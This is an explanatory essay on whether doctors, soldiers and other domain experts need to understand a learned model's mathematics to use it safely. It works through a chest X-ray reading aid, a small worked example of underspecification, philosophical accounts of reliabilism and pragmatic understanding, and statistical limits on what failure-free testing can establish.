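# Whether experts need to understand the mathematics of a learned model to use it safely

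## What there is to know about a learned model, and who knows it

qXR-Detect is a program that marks suspicious regions on chest X-rays. A radiologist opens a patient's film and sees, beside the original, a copy on which the program has highlighted regions and sorted them into six categories: lung, pleura (the lining of the lungs), bone, the middle of the chest with the heart, hardware, and other. The American regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared the program on 16 January of that year as a reading aid for films of adults. The doctor may not take its output as the primary reading. She knows what a collapsed lung looks like. As a rule she does not know the equations behind the marks.

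The program is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Weather forecasters, engineers and military officers also act on the outputs of learned models. Like the radiologist, they are domain experts, skilled in the field where the model is used but not in building models. People disagree about whether domain experts need to understand a model's mathematics to use it safely. One side holds that testing and hands-on practice can replace that knowledge. Much depends on what "understanding the model" means, since the phrase covers at least four different things.

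### Fitting and testing

The program receives a film as a grid of brightness values. It multiplies these values by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, puts the sums through many more rounds of the same steps, and ends with scores for the possible findings. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. Training uses films that people have already labeled with the right answer. The procedure compares the program's scores with those answers, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, shifts the weight a little in that direction, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Qure.ai, the Indian company that makes qXR-Detect, used about 2.5 million chest X-rays from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil. It then froze the weights, so the program does not keep learning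 while the doctor works.

A model with enough weights can reproduce the answers for its training films and still do badly on all others. Developers therefore test it on cases not used in training. For a test that Qure.ai reported to the FDA, three annotators marked films that came mostly from 40 American states, and the company compared the program's output with their marks. It reported the result for each category as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen film with a finding above a randomly chosen film without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.879 for bone to 0.958 for hardware, with 0.893 for the lung.

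Such figures hold for films like the test films. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on machine-learning theory, states the limit formally. The training cases come from one probability distribution, later cases may come from another, and features that predicted well in the first may be irrelevant or misleading in the second. Distribution shift is this difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases that arrive in use. In a hospital, ordinary changes can cause it. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025), a syllabus from four radiology and medical-physics societies, lists a new patient population, a new scanner and a new imaging protocol among the causes.

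### Four kinds of knowledge

The training mathematics consists of the equations for the model's structure and for the procedure that fits it to data. For qXR-Detect, these describe a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small sliding filters, and the rule for adjusting its weights. Anyone can learn these equations from a textbook, and they are much the same for chest X-rays as for other kinds of images.

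The learned function is the rule training produced for turning inputs into outputs, and it is encoded in the fitted numbers. A person who understood it could look at a film and predict, without running the program, where it would place a mark and what in the image would cause that mark.

Another thing to know is what the developers trained the model to predict, and on which data. qXR-Detect's test compared the model's output with the judgement of three annotators, not with biopsy results, so a high score means agreement with people who read films. The quantity that developers can measure is often only a proxy for the one people care about, and some proxy targets have gone badly wrong.

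The last thing to know about a model is its error record, meaning how often it errs, on which cases and in which direction. American rules require makers of such software to describe in the labelling the situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality. The rule appears in the full clearance file, which Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA documents, has put online. The same file reports a study in which 18 doctors read 301 cases with and without qXR-Detect. With it they caught 93.4 per cent of the real findings, up from 89.0. They correctly passed 62.2 per cent of the clean cases, up from 55.6, so even with the program they raised a false alarm on more than a third of them.

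This last kind of knowledge requires no equations. According to Innolitics' copy of its clearance, ChestView US, a rival product, draws a solid box around a region when its score passes a strict threshold and a dotted box when the score passes only a laxer one. If the program cannot process an examination because it falls outside the approved use or lacks some information, it displays "OUT OF SCOPE" with a reason. A radiologist can learn from the manual what a dotted box means, and from some months of reading examinations how often one is a false alarm. She then has operational understanding, which means she knows from tests and use what the tool does, where it errs and what to do when it errs.

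### A model with two inputs

An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, separates the training mathematics from the learned function. Suppose a model judges chest films for pneumonia from two yes-or-no inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if the film has a dense patch in the lung and 0 if not. Let x₂ be 1 if the film comes from a portable machine at the bedside and 0 if it comes from the fixed machine in the clinic. The score is

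s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the program marks the film if s is above 0.5. Training looks for the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the average of (s − y)² over all films as small as possible, where y is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the rest. At each step it subtracts from each weight 0.1 times the slope of that average with respect to the weight. There is no more training mathematics than this.

A hospital supplies 100 films. Fifty are from patients with pneumonia. These films all show the patch, and all were taken with the bedside machine because the patients were too ill to leave their beds. The other fifty are from healthy people who walked to the clinic, so the bedside machine wasn't used, and their films don't show the patch. On a healthy film, s is 0 whatever the weights are, which is the right answer, so only the sick patients' films change the weights. The slope is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both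 weights.

If training starts at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0, the slope is −0.4, so each weight rises by 0.04, to 0.64 and 0.04. At the next step the slope is −0.32, and each weight rises by 0.032. The weights keep rising by equal amounts until they add up to 1, so training ends at 0.8 and 0.2. If it had started at 0 and 0.6, it would have ended at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Film | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
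|---|---|---|
| Patch, bedside machine (as in training) | 1.0, marked | 1.0, marked |
| No patch, clinic machine (as in training) | 0, not marked | 0, not marked |
| Patch, clinic machine (new) | 0.8, marked | 0.2, not marked |
| No patch, bedside machine (new) | 0.2, not marked | 0.8, marked |

Both fitted models are perfect on the training films, and both would be perfect on any number of held-back films from the same hospital if the pattern there stayed the same. But when a patient with a dense patch comes to the clinic, one model marks the film and the other does not. Someone who knows every equation above and has all 100 films still cannot tell whether a given model will mark the film, because that depends on the starting values, which are usually picked by a random-number generator. They have to look at the fitted weights or try the case.

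The patch and the machine are perfectly correlated in this example to keep the arithmetic short. If ten of the sick patients had come to the clinic on foot, both starts would have led to a weight of 1 for the patch and 0 for the machine, removing the machine from the rule. But the data would then determine the weights, and a person who knew only the equations would still not know what the model had learned.

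Real networks have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if many settings of the weights do equally well on held-out data, even when the model's design and training data are fixed. Its examples show that arbitrary choices that don't change the test score can have substantial effects when the model is used in a new setting.

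### The developers' position

Anyone who can see the weights of a model with only two can read off the function it has learned. Large networks have millions of weights or far more, and neither the people who build them nor the people who use them can read off the function from a list of weights. The forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* says that developers understand the training procedure and the architecture, but not the algorithms the trained network carries out, apart from pieces that researchers have laboriously recovered from its insides.

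That is one person's statement from the time of GPT-4, but the paperwork for qXR-Detect supports it. Under the change plan in the file on Innolitics, Qure.ai may retrain the model on new films, or replace part of the network with a different design, a vision transformer, without asking for a new clearance. The company lists "new failure modes due to architectural change" among the risks of the replacement, and its remedy is to compare the old and new versions on identical data. Its engineers presumably know the mathematics of both designs thoroughly, but they still have to test the new version to find out what it does.

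A commenter under the forum post objected that by this standard nobody understands the weather, the immune system or the inside of a jet engine either, yet people still board aircraft. The poster replied that many people are at ease with AI because they take it for ordinary software, which they assume somebody understood. The objection is a good argument against the idea that a thing is unfit for use merely because its mechanism isn't understood. But it does little to show that a particular model is fit for use, because weather forecasts have a long record of measured errors and a new model may have hardly any record.

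### Safe use

Safe use requires more than a high average score. The user must know when to rely on the output, when to override it and when to stop using the tool. The radiologist relies on qXR-Detect when a mark prompts her to re-examine a rib she had passed over. She overrides it when it marks a shadow she recognises as harmless, or fails to mark a nodule she can see. She stops using it, or at least calls someone, when the department has installed a new X-ray machine and marks begin to appear in odd places. Kitamura and colleagues ask that users know performance can drop suddenly and have a named contact to alert. Stopping is perhaps the hardest of the three decisions, because no single film shows that the conditions of use (the mix of cases, people, equipment and settings) have changed.

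All this applies to people who use a finished model. Whoever builds or fits one must also decide which data to collect, who labels them and where to set the threshold for a mark. *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, an interview study, lists data quality, expert labels and the choice of thresholds for clinical risk among the things developers must understand beyond what users know. People in the same profession can be users or builders. A doctor who fits a model to her own clinic's records with off-the-shelf software is a builder for that purpose, so an argument that users don't need the mathematics does not automatically apply to her.

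Medical educators have not agreed on how much users need to know. In their syllabus, Kitamura and colleagues expect users to know a tool's cleared purpose, its "distinctly non-human failure modes" and how inputs unlike the training data affect it. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found studies recommending that medical students learn core computer science and the technology underlying AI. It also found the view that doctors don't need to fully understand a black-box model as long as someone can validate the outcomes.

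### Two statements of the claim

Two essays on military AI make the case that users can do without the mathematics, but both require more understanding than they first appear to. In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, published in War on the Rocks, Eichler and Thompson, a US Air Force pilot and a data engineer, imagine a soldier whose small drone reports three men a kilometre ahead, with a 59 per cent chance that they are hostile. He can investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or call for a strike. They write that an infantryman does not need to know how to build a neural network or the full mathematics behind one, but he does need to understand probability, his own biases and, in general terms, how the software arrives at its answer. Otherwise, they expect him either to defer to the machine or to dismiss it once it seems to have been wrong, as many people dismissed the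 2016 election forecasts that had given Donald Trump about a 30 per cent chance of winning. A soldier with a rough idea of the model may also notice what it leaves out, such as how local fighters dress.

They exempt only what they call restrained AI, such as autopilots and missile guidance, which has few variables and outcomes fixed in advance. For all other AI, they want classes in statistics and psychology, and specialists in the units to help.

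Even this list leaves out the software's error record. Eichler and Thompson take the 59 per cent to mean that 59 in 100 such groups are hostile and 41 are not. That is correct only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 59 in 100 of the groups it has scored at that level were hostile. A course in probability explains what calibration is, but checking whether this software is calibrated for this valley and these people requires the error record. Eichler and Thompson base their essay on their experience in government and offer no trial in which soldiers with the training decided better than soldiers without it.

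In *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology* (Breaking Defense, 2020), Clark and Patt, fellows at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, compare operating an AI system to leading a squad. They write that an officer does not need biology to lead his subordinates, but he does need to know what they know, what drives them and where they are weak. Similarly, operators need not know or write the algorithms, but they do need to understand the data, the system's goals or "objective functions", and how it will pursue them. Clark and Patt think extensive technical training for soldiers is expensive and fades quickly.

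But an objective function is part of the training mathematics. In the two-input example, it is the average of (s − y)². Knowing "how the system will pursue its goals" comes close to knowing the learned function, which for a large network even the developers can mostly discover only by trying it out. The comparison with subordinates also makes the machine seem more predictable than it is, because an officer has known people all his life and can guess how a tired sergeant will go wrong.

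The answers to Clark and Patt's questions about data, however, are well worth having. An operator who knew that every patient with a patch in those 100 films had been X-rayed in bed could tell that nobody had tested the model on a patient in the clinic. He could not predict what the model would do with such a patient, but he would have reason enough to check the film himself.

So both essays say users can skip most of the training mathematics, but neither treats tests and practice as sufficient without some knowledge of the model's data, goal or workings. A philosophical position called computational reliabilism defends the bolder view that users don't need to understand the workings either. It holds that a reliable process justifies belief in a computer's output even if the process is opaque.

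## The argument that a tool can be trusted without knowing how it works

Computational reliabilism is a recent version of an older argument about tools. The argument has four steps:

1. To use a tool safely, a person needs justified expectations about when its output is right.
2. Such expectations are justified when they rest on good evidence of how the tool behaves.
3. Tests and a record of past use can supply that evidence, even if the user never learns how the tool works.
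4. Knowledge of the mechanism is therefore one route to justified expectations and not the only one.

This conclusion applies to the people who use a tool, not those who build it, and it leaves open whether the tests of any particular tool are good enough. For a learned model, it also depends on what counts as the mechanism. Knowing the training mathematics is not much of an alternative to testing, as in the case of the two-input pneumonia model. Understanding the learned function would be an alternative, but for large networks nobody understands more than pieces of it.

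### Two centuries with the wrong theory

Philosophers of science often use microscopes to argue that people can trust a tool without knowing how it works, much as the philosopher Alex John London uses medicines. In *Microscopes*, Ian Hacking (1983) points out that people had used the instrument for two centuries before anyone knew how it worked. They thought it was a stronger magnifying glass, in which lenses bend the light from a specimen into a larger picture, until Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that this was wrong.

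Abbe asked how a lens can show fine parallel lines as separate lines. When light passes through closely spaced lines, some of it goes straight on and some bends off to the sides, at angles that depend on the spacing. The lens has to collect the straight light and at least the first of the bent beams, which combine to form the image. If no bent beam enters the lens, the lines don't appear in the image, however much the instrument magnifies.

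So users had the wrong theory but rightly believed much of what they saw. In 1910, English makers who worked mostly from experience, with a few ideas from Abbe, were still building instruments as good as Zeiss's or better. Hacking also describes a later instrument, the field emission microscope, which produced pictures of large molecules. Its users first thought the pictures were something like shadows. They later learned that the pictures came from diffraction, the bending that Abbe had studied, and kept trusting them.

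Hacking writes of the microscope, "You do not need theory to use one." He thinks users need practice in handling specimens, not just looking at them. A beginner can't tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he starts dissecting a fly under the lens. A biologist who pushes a tiny glass needle into a cell, and sees it go through the wall, becomes surer that the wall is there. Some microscopes produce false fringes around objects, but a user can learn from experience to ignore them without knowing the optics that explains them.

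A second instrument can also settle whether something is real. When Hacking first worked in a laboratory, electron microscopes showed small dots in blood platelets. The dots might have been part of the platelets, or they might have been artefacts, produced by the instrument or the preparation. The researchers mounted slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen itself gives off. The dots appeared in the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove them artefacts and changed his mind within five minutes. The two instruments have almost no physics in common, so Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.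 The researchers could therefore conclude that the dots were real without knowing what they were.

The grid can be used to test microscopes because its pattern is already known. Its makers draw the grid and its letters large in ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Anyone who then sees the same letters through a dozen kinds of microscope has good reason to trust all those microscopes, at least for shapes of that size.

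Hacking's history also shows that, for a long stretch of the microscope's two centuries of use, before such checks existed, practice alone failed to separate artefacts from structure. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, banned the microscope from his laboratory because people who look at blurred images each see in their own way. Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible for its time. In the 1860s microscopists were still debating whether certain globules belonged to living matter, when in fact they came from the instrument. Few memorable discoveries date from before 1860, and the most immediate cause of the later surge was new dyes that made transparent tissue visible. Hacking also grants that people who make microscopes need theory, that agreement between instruments is not conclusive, and that microscopy is blind without biochemistry.

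For a radiologist, the closest equivalent to Skaer's second microscope is a CT scan or biopsy of the region the program marked. A second network trained on the same films is a much weaker check, because both networks may have learned the same accidental pattern in the data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply this standard to astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to image the surroundings of black holes, and its data are so sparse that many different images fit them. Learned models could speed up the analysis, which is slow enough that an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder would trust such models only where other methods provide independent checks, and in those cases they see little need for models that people can interpret. They find a more serious problem in the simulations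 of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which are themselves opaque and can pass their biases on to any learned model that depends on them.

### Epistemic opacity

A microscope user can study the optics, but a computer program may carry out more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if, being human, she could not know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take these elements to be the steps that justify the result, so a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to those steps and cannot check them all in a finite time.

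Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds both versions too narrow. He asks how large a relevant element should be. If solving the equations for one moment of simulated time counts as one element, there may be few enough for a scientist to know the outcome of each, but if every addition counts, it is doubtful that each one matters. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why it produces its outcomes.

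His proposal fits learned models better. A person could check every multiplication in a small network by hand and still not know why it marked one film and passed another. By the same standard, a radiologist who took a course in the training mathematics would still find qXR-Detect largely opaque.

### Reliable processes

If people had to check every step of a computation before they could justifiably believe its result, hardly anyone could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, which would not follow if a bad machine had made it by luck. Durán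 and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, applies the theory to computer simulations. A person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even if she has not followed the computation.

In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no reason to think it is. A hospital should have such a reason before it relies on a tool. Durán and Formanek therefore add that anyone who calls a simulation reliable must have reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that starts from random numbers is reliable only if the program that generates them is. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

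They name four sources of reasons to trust a program. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its model's equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results on which differently built models agree. In one of their examples, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one followed individual people and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. The population-based simulation made the epidemic larger by 5 to 10 per cent of the population, which the modellers could explain by its assumption that people mix evenly. The third source is the history of successes and failures with the techniques used in the program. The fourth, expert knowledge, is rather weak on its own because experts can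 be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists have to rely on it more where data for validation are scarce.

This ranking suits simulations, which start from equations that people wrote to describe the world. A chest X-ray model has no such equations for pneumonia. Verification can show that its software runs as designed, but not that the model learned the right thing, so trust in the model has to depend more on validation.

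*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to learned models and replaces the four sources with a wider set of "reliability indicators" of three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases. Scientific practice covers how well the program incorporates established knowledge and how skilled the people involved are. The third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication and a research community's acceptance or rejection of results.

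Durán adds the last two because high accuracy can accompany a worthless claim. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95 per cent of faces sorted correctly, which is not what an AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and that the network was not connected to any knowledge of either. A person would therefore not be justified in believing that a stranger is a criminal because the network classified him as one.

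His example of better practice is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers for existing knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. But other researchers warned that the drug might weaken defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immune systems, and the team that proposed it largely accepted the warning. A test of the system's search accuracy would not have revealed this risk.

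Durán doesn't say how much weight to give each indicator or what to do when they conflict. A hospital can use his theory to decide what kinds of evidence to ask for, but not to judge when it has enough.

### A feel for the system

Reliabilism is about whether to believe an output, but safe use also requires knowing what to do with it. Philosophers have therefore studied what people learn by working with an opaque system. In *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006), Johannes Lenhard discusses nanoscale simulations, where both the material and the simulation behave in surprising ways. Researchers run such a simulation many times, vary the calculation, and view the results as pictures. Lenhard argues that this can give them a feeling for the model's behaviour and the ability to control phenomena, even if the model remains opaque. He calls this a pragmatic kind of understanding.

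Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, thinks that pragmatic understanding requires more than ability. Anyone with normal sight can see an X-ray, but seeing it is not enough to understand anything. A radiologist who finds a tumour in it scans, classifies and judges on purpose, and she had to practise to become good at this. On Stuart's account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her goals, and deserves credit for acquiring them. Her understanding is of what she can do with the system, and she need not be able to state her method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists whose skills often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

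Stuart counts a skill as more developed the better it holds up when the environment changes. This measure is more useful to a patient than deciding whether such a skill deserves to be called understanding. A radiologist who reads the program's marks well only with the department's old scanner is less skilled than one who can also read them well with the new scanner. Stuart offers two versions of his account, one of which requires people to recognise correctly that they have the skill, and he does not choose between them. The stricter version seems right for safe use, since a person who misjudges her own skill with a tool will override the tool at the wrong times.

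Lenhard's researchers can also change one thing, run the simulation again and watch what happens. But a radiologist usually sees only the cases her patients bring, and she may never find out whether the program was right about them.

### Reliable under some conditions

No tool is reliable everywhere. An espresso machine that works in a kitchen may not work on a mountain. The conditions under which a learned model is reliable can be narrow and hard to see. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded on the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local doctors judged best. Its American record was therefore a poor guide to how well it would fit practice elsewhere, though the disagreement doesn't prove the program was wrong.

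A program can also become unreliable without changing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a detector that recognises Covid-19 but mistakes SARS for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it reports Covid in nine out of ten patients with either disease and never in anyone else. About 99 per cent of its Covid diagnoses would be correct in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but only half would be correct in a hospital with 100 of each.

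Reliabilists can reply that they always claimed reliability only under particular conditions. Durán says that a program may be reliable only locally, and a hospital can test the program on its own patients and keep checking. The reply is sound, but it adds the requirement that users have some way of noticing when conditions have changed. The comparison with microscopes is weakest here, because light diffracts the same way in every hospital, while a learned function may depend on a correlation that exists in only one.

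### Right by luck

Vandenburgh also argues that reliability, even under the right conditions, isn't enough for trust. He starts from research by DeGrave and colleagues on models that detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients with and without the disease came from two collections that differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. A model could use that space to do well in tests. If patients happened to stand the right way, it could also do well in practice. Its diagnoses would then be mostly true, but for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

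Philosophers have a stock example of this kind of luck. Someone looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14, and the time happens to be 8:14. His belief about the time is true, and he had good reason to trust a clock, yet he doesn't know what time it is. Another example is a bus accident in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses. Blue Bus is probably responsible, but a court would want evidence about this particular accident.

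Vandenburgh argues that such beliefs fall short of knowledge because they could easily have been false. Knowledge has to meet what philosophers call the safety condition, which requires that the belief also be true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. Someone who looked at the stopped clock a minute later would still read 8:14 and be wrong. Similarly, a patient with healthy lungs could easily have stood like the Covid patients in the training images. DeGrave and colleagues tested something close to this by generating images that combined healthy lungs with the background features of Covid patients, and the model did worse on them.

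Vandenburgh reports that some reliabilists think a model's reliance on an odd feature matters only if it leads to errors in practice. That answer is inadequate if "practice" means the cases seen so far. It is better if reliability means, as Durán defines it, how a program would perform across the range of cases it might be given. By that definition, a model that would fail if patients stood differently was unreliable all along, and the remedy is to test it on patients who do.

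Nor does the safety condition require anyone to understand the mechanism, as a small example of Vandenburgh's shows. A model has to report whether x is 1 or 0, and it also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 1 or 0 as well. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0. If x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The irrelevant input enters the calculation, so an explanation of the model would quite properly mention it, but the answer is right in all four cases. What counts for safety is how the output would change if the inputs changed, and one can find that out by changing them.

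No test can vary everything, so someone still has to decide which inputs to change, and few people would think of the space above a patient's shoulders in a chest X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues used methods that highlight which parts of an image influence the output, and the results suggested what to vary. Trying to look inside a model can therefore improve the tests, though it can't replace them.

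Vandenburgh's standard may also be higher than a radiologist needs. By trust he means believing an output without further inquiry. A doctor who treats a mark as a reason to look again is still inquiring, and she can reasonably act on a signal that is right only most of the time. His standard is more appropriate for a program that issues diagnoses on its own. Overall accuracy would be a very weak reason to trust such a program, because if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98 per cent of the time.

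### Somebody has to know

A typical user cannot produce or judge much of the evidence that a tool is reliable. Durán's indicators of reliability include the choice of network design, the treatment of errors and the settings that developers fix before training. A radiologist could not say whether these were well chosen. Even a validation study takes some technical knowledge to assess, because the developers may have tuned the program until it did well on that test. Durán's account of why people trust microscopes also includes the laws of optics, because makers use these laws to build and calibrate the instrument.

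Defenders of the argument can accept all this. They claimed only that the user does not need to know the mechanism, and Hacking said from the start that makers need theory. Durán also points out that doctors and chemists often have little idea how a program's key features work, yet developers need their help to judge whether it is reliable. For example, a radiologist would probably notice that a test set contains no patients who could walk to the clinic, but a statistician may not.

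But the reply makes the user's confidence depend on other people as well as on tests and practice. She relies on them to have understood the tests and reported them honestly, so her expectations are justified only if that reliance is justified.

### Running a model at will

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a much stronger claim. He argues that being able to run a model at will, without seeing inside it, is both necessary and sufficient for trust. He describes a ladder of access. At level 0 people are unaware of the model, at level 1 they know of it but can run it only to a limited extent, at level 2 they can run it as they like, and at level 3 they can also see and understand its workings. Trust, for Shen, always concerns a "contract", which specifies a task, the kind of data the model will meet and what counts as success. A person judges how likely the model is to fulfil the contract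 from "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model does. In symbols, she estimates

P(the model fulfils the contract | behaviour certificates)

This framing is useful because it makes people say what they are trusting the model to do. But the claim that running the model is necessary is too strong. Nobody needs to run the two-input pneumonia model if they can see its weights. Shen accepts that knowing the inside can be enough for simple models and contracts, and he claims only that running the model is necessary for "many real problems".

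His own examples also count against it if the user is the one who must run the model. He notes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand until they come to trust the device. A patient cannot run his pacemaker at will, but he has his doctors' word, the device's record, and an independent check at his wrist. It is more plausible that, for complex models, somebody must have run the model extensively and the user needs access to what they found.

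Shen's proof that running a model is sufficient takes only a few lines, because the conclusion follows almost directly from his definitions. He defines Level 2 as the access people need to find out how the model performs on any task and dataset. If they can find that out, they can judge whether it will fulfil the contract. But running a model yields only outputs, and to know whether an output is right, a person needs an independent source of correct answers for cases like the ones she will meet. Shen discusses situations in which such cases are not available. People then have to reason from substitutes, however often they can run the model.

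Testers cannot run a model on every possible input. An image of 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁶⁴ forms, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years, and a chest X-ray has vastly more possible forms. Testers can therefore try only a sample of inputs, and they have to infer from it how the model will behave on the rest.

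Shen concedes that reaching trust this way can take enormous effort in practice. He also writes that it can be surprisingly hard for someone without expert knowledge of both machine learning and the field of use to tell whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. His example is early medical models trained on one hospital's patients. The evidence supported good performance at that hospital, but people wrongly concluded that the models would work at another.

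## How much testing can establish

Generalizing from a sample of test cases to all other cases is simplest when the model makes no mistakes in the test. Even a perfect result doesn't prove that the model is safe, and its value as evidence depends on how many cases the model passed and where they came from.

### A test without failures

Suppose a model errs on a fraction p of cases. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor model can have a lucky run, so the tester looks for the error rate at which a clean run would take rare luck. By convention, rare means 5 per cent, and the rate is the solution of

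(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 test cases, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a model with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular model's error rate is that low also depends on what evidence there was of its accuracy before the test.

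If only 60 of the 3,000 cases come from one group, such as patients with a pacemaker, the formula gives a bound of 3/60, or 5 per cent, for that group. The other 2,940 cases are evidence about these patients only if the tester has some reason to think the model handles both groups alike.

A single mistake in the 3,000 cases raises the overall bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. A model that errs on 0.1 per cent of cases has only a one in twenty chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. For a three in four chance, its error rate has to be about ten times lower. To demonstrate a given error rate, a developer therefore needs a model whose actual rate is much lower, or a much larger test.

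Hardly any tool for reading X-rays would get through 3,000 films without a mistake of some kind. The formula is more useful for one grave kind of mistake, such as missing a collapsed lung, and then n counts only the films on which the model could have made it. The study of doctors using qXR-Detect had 301 cases. If ten of them had shown a collapsed lung and the program had marked all ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30, because it overshoots when n is small.)

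### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the cases are independent. Suppose a test uses 3,000 films from 300 patients, ten films each. A program that misreads one film because of a patient's unusual ribcage will probably misread all ten of his films. The test is therefore equivalent to between 300 and 3,000 independent cases, and the bound lies between 1 and 0.1 per cent.

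The test cases must also come from the conditions in which the model will be used. The two-input pneumonia model could pass a test on a million films from the hospital where it was trained, because no patient there with a dense patch walked to the clinic. For patients who do, n is zero and the test gives no bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set the same requirement for ordinary software. They add that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A good test result can therefore stop applying when the mix of cases changes, and it may never have applied if the model behaves differently under test.

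Testing also requires correct answers to check the model against. If the experts who label the test films are wrong about one film in a hundred, the test cannot show that a model is wrong less often than that.

Finally, a record of failure-free operation applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a network can change every weight, so a record without failures under the old weights is at best weak evidence about how the network will perform with the new ones.

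### One failure in a billion hours

An error rate of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for a reading aid, but some systems have to be far safer. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophe from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

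If n counts hours instead of cases, the 3/n bound falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour only after 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a system that is allowed to fail once in 10⁹ ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure. They remark that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

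They also examined ways around this, including fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment with real programs, the failure rate of one program fell steadily as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely.

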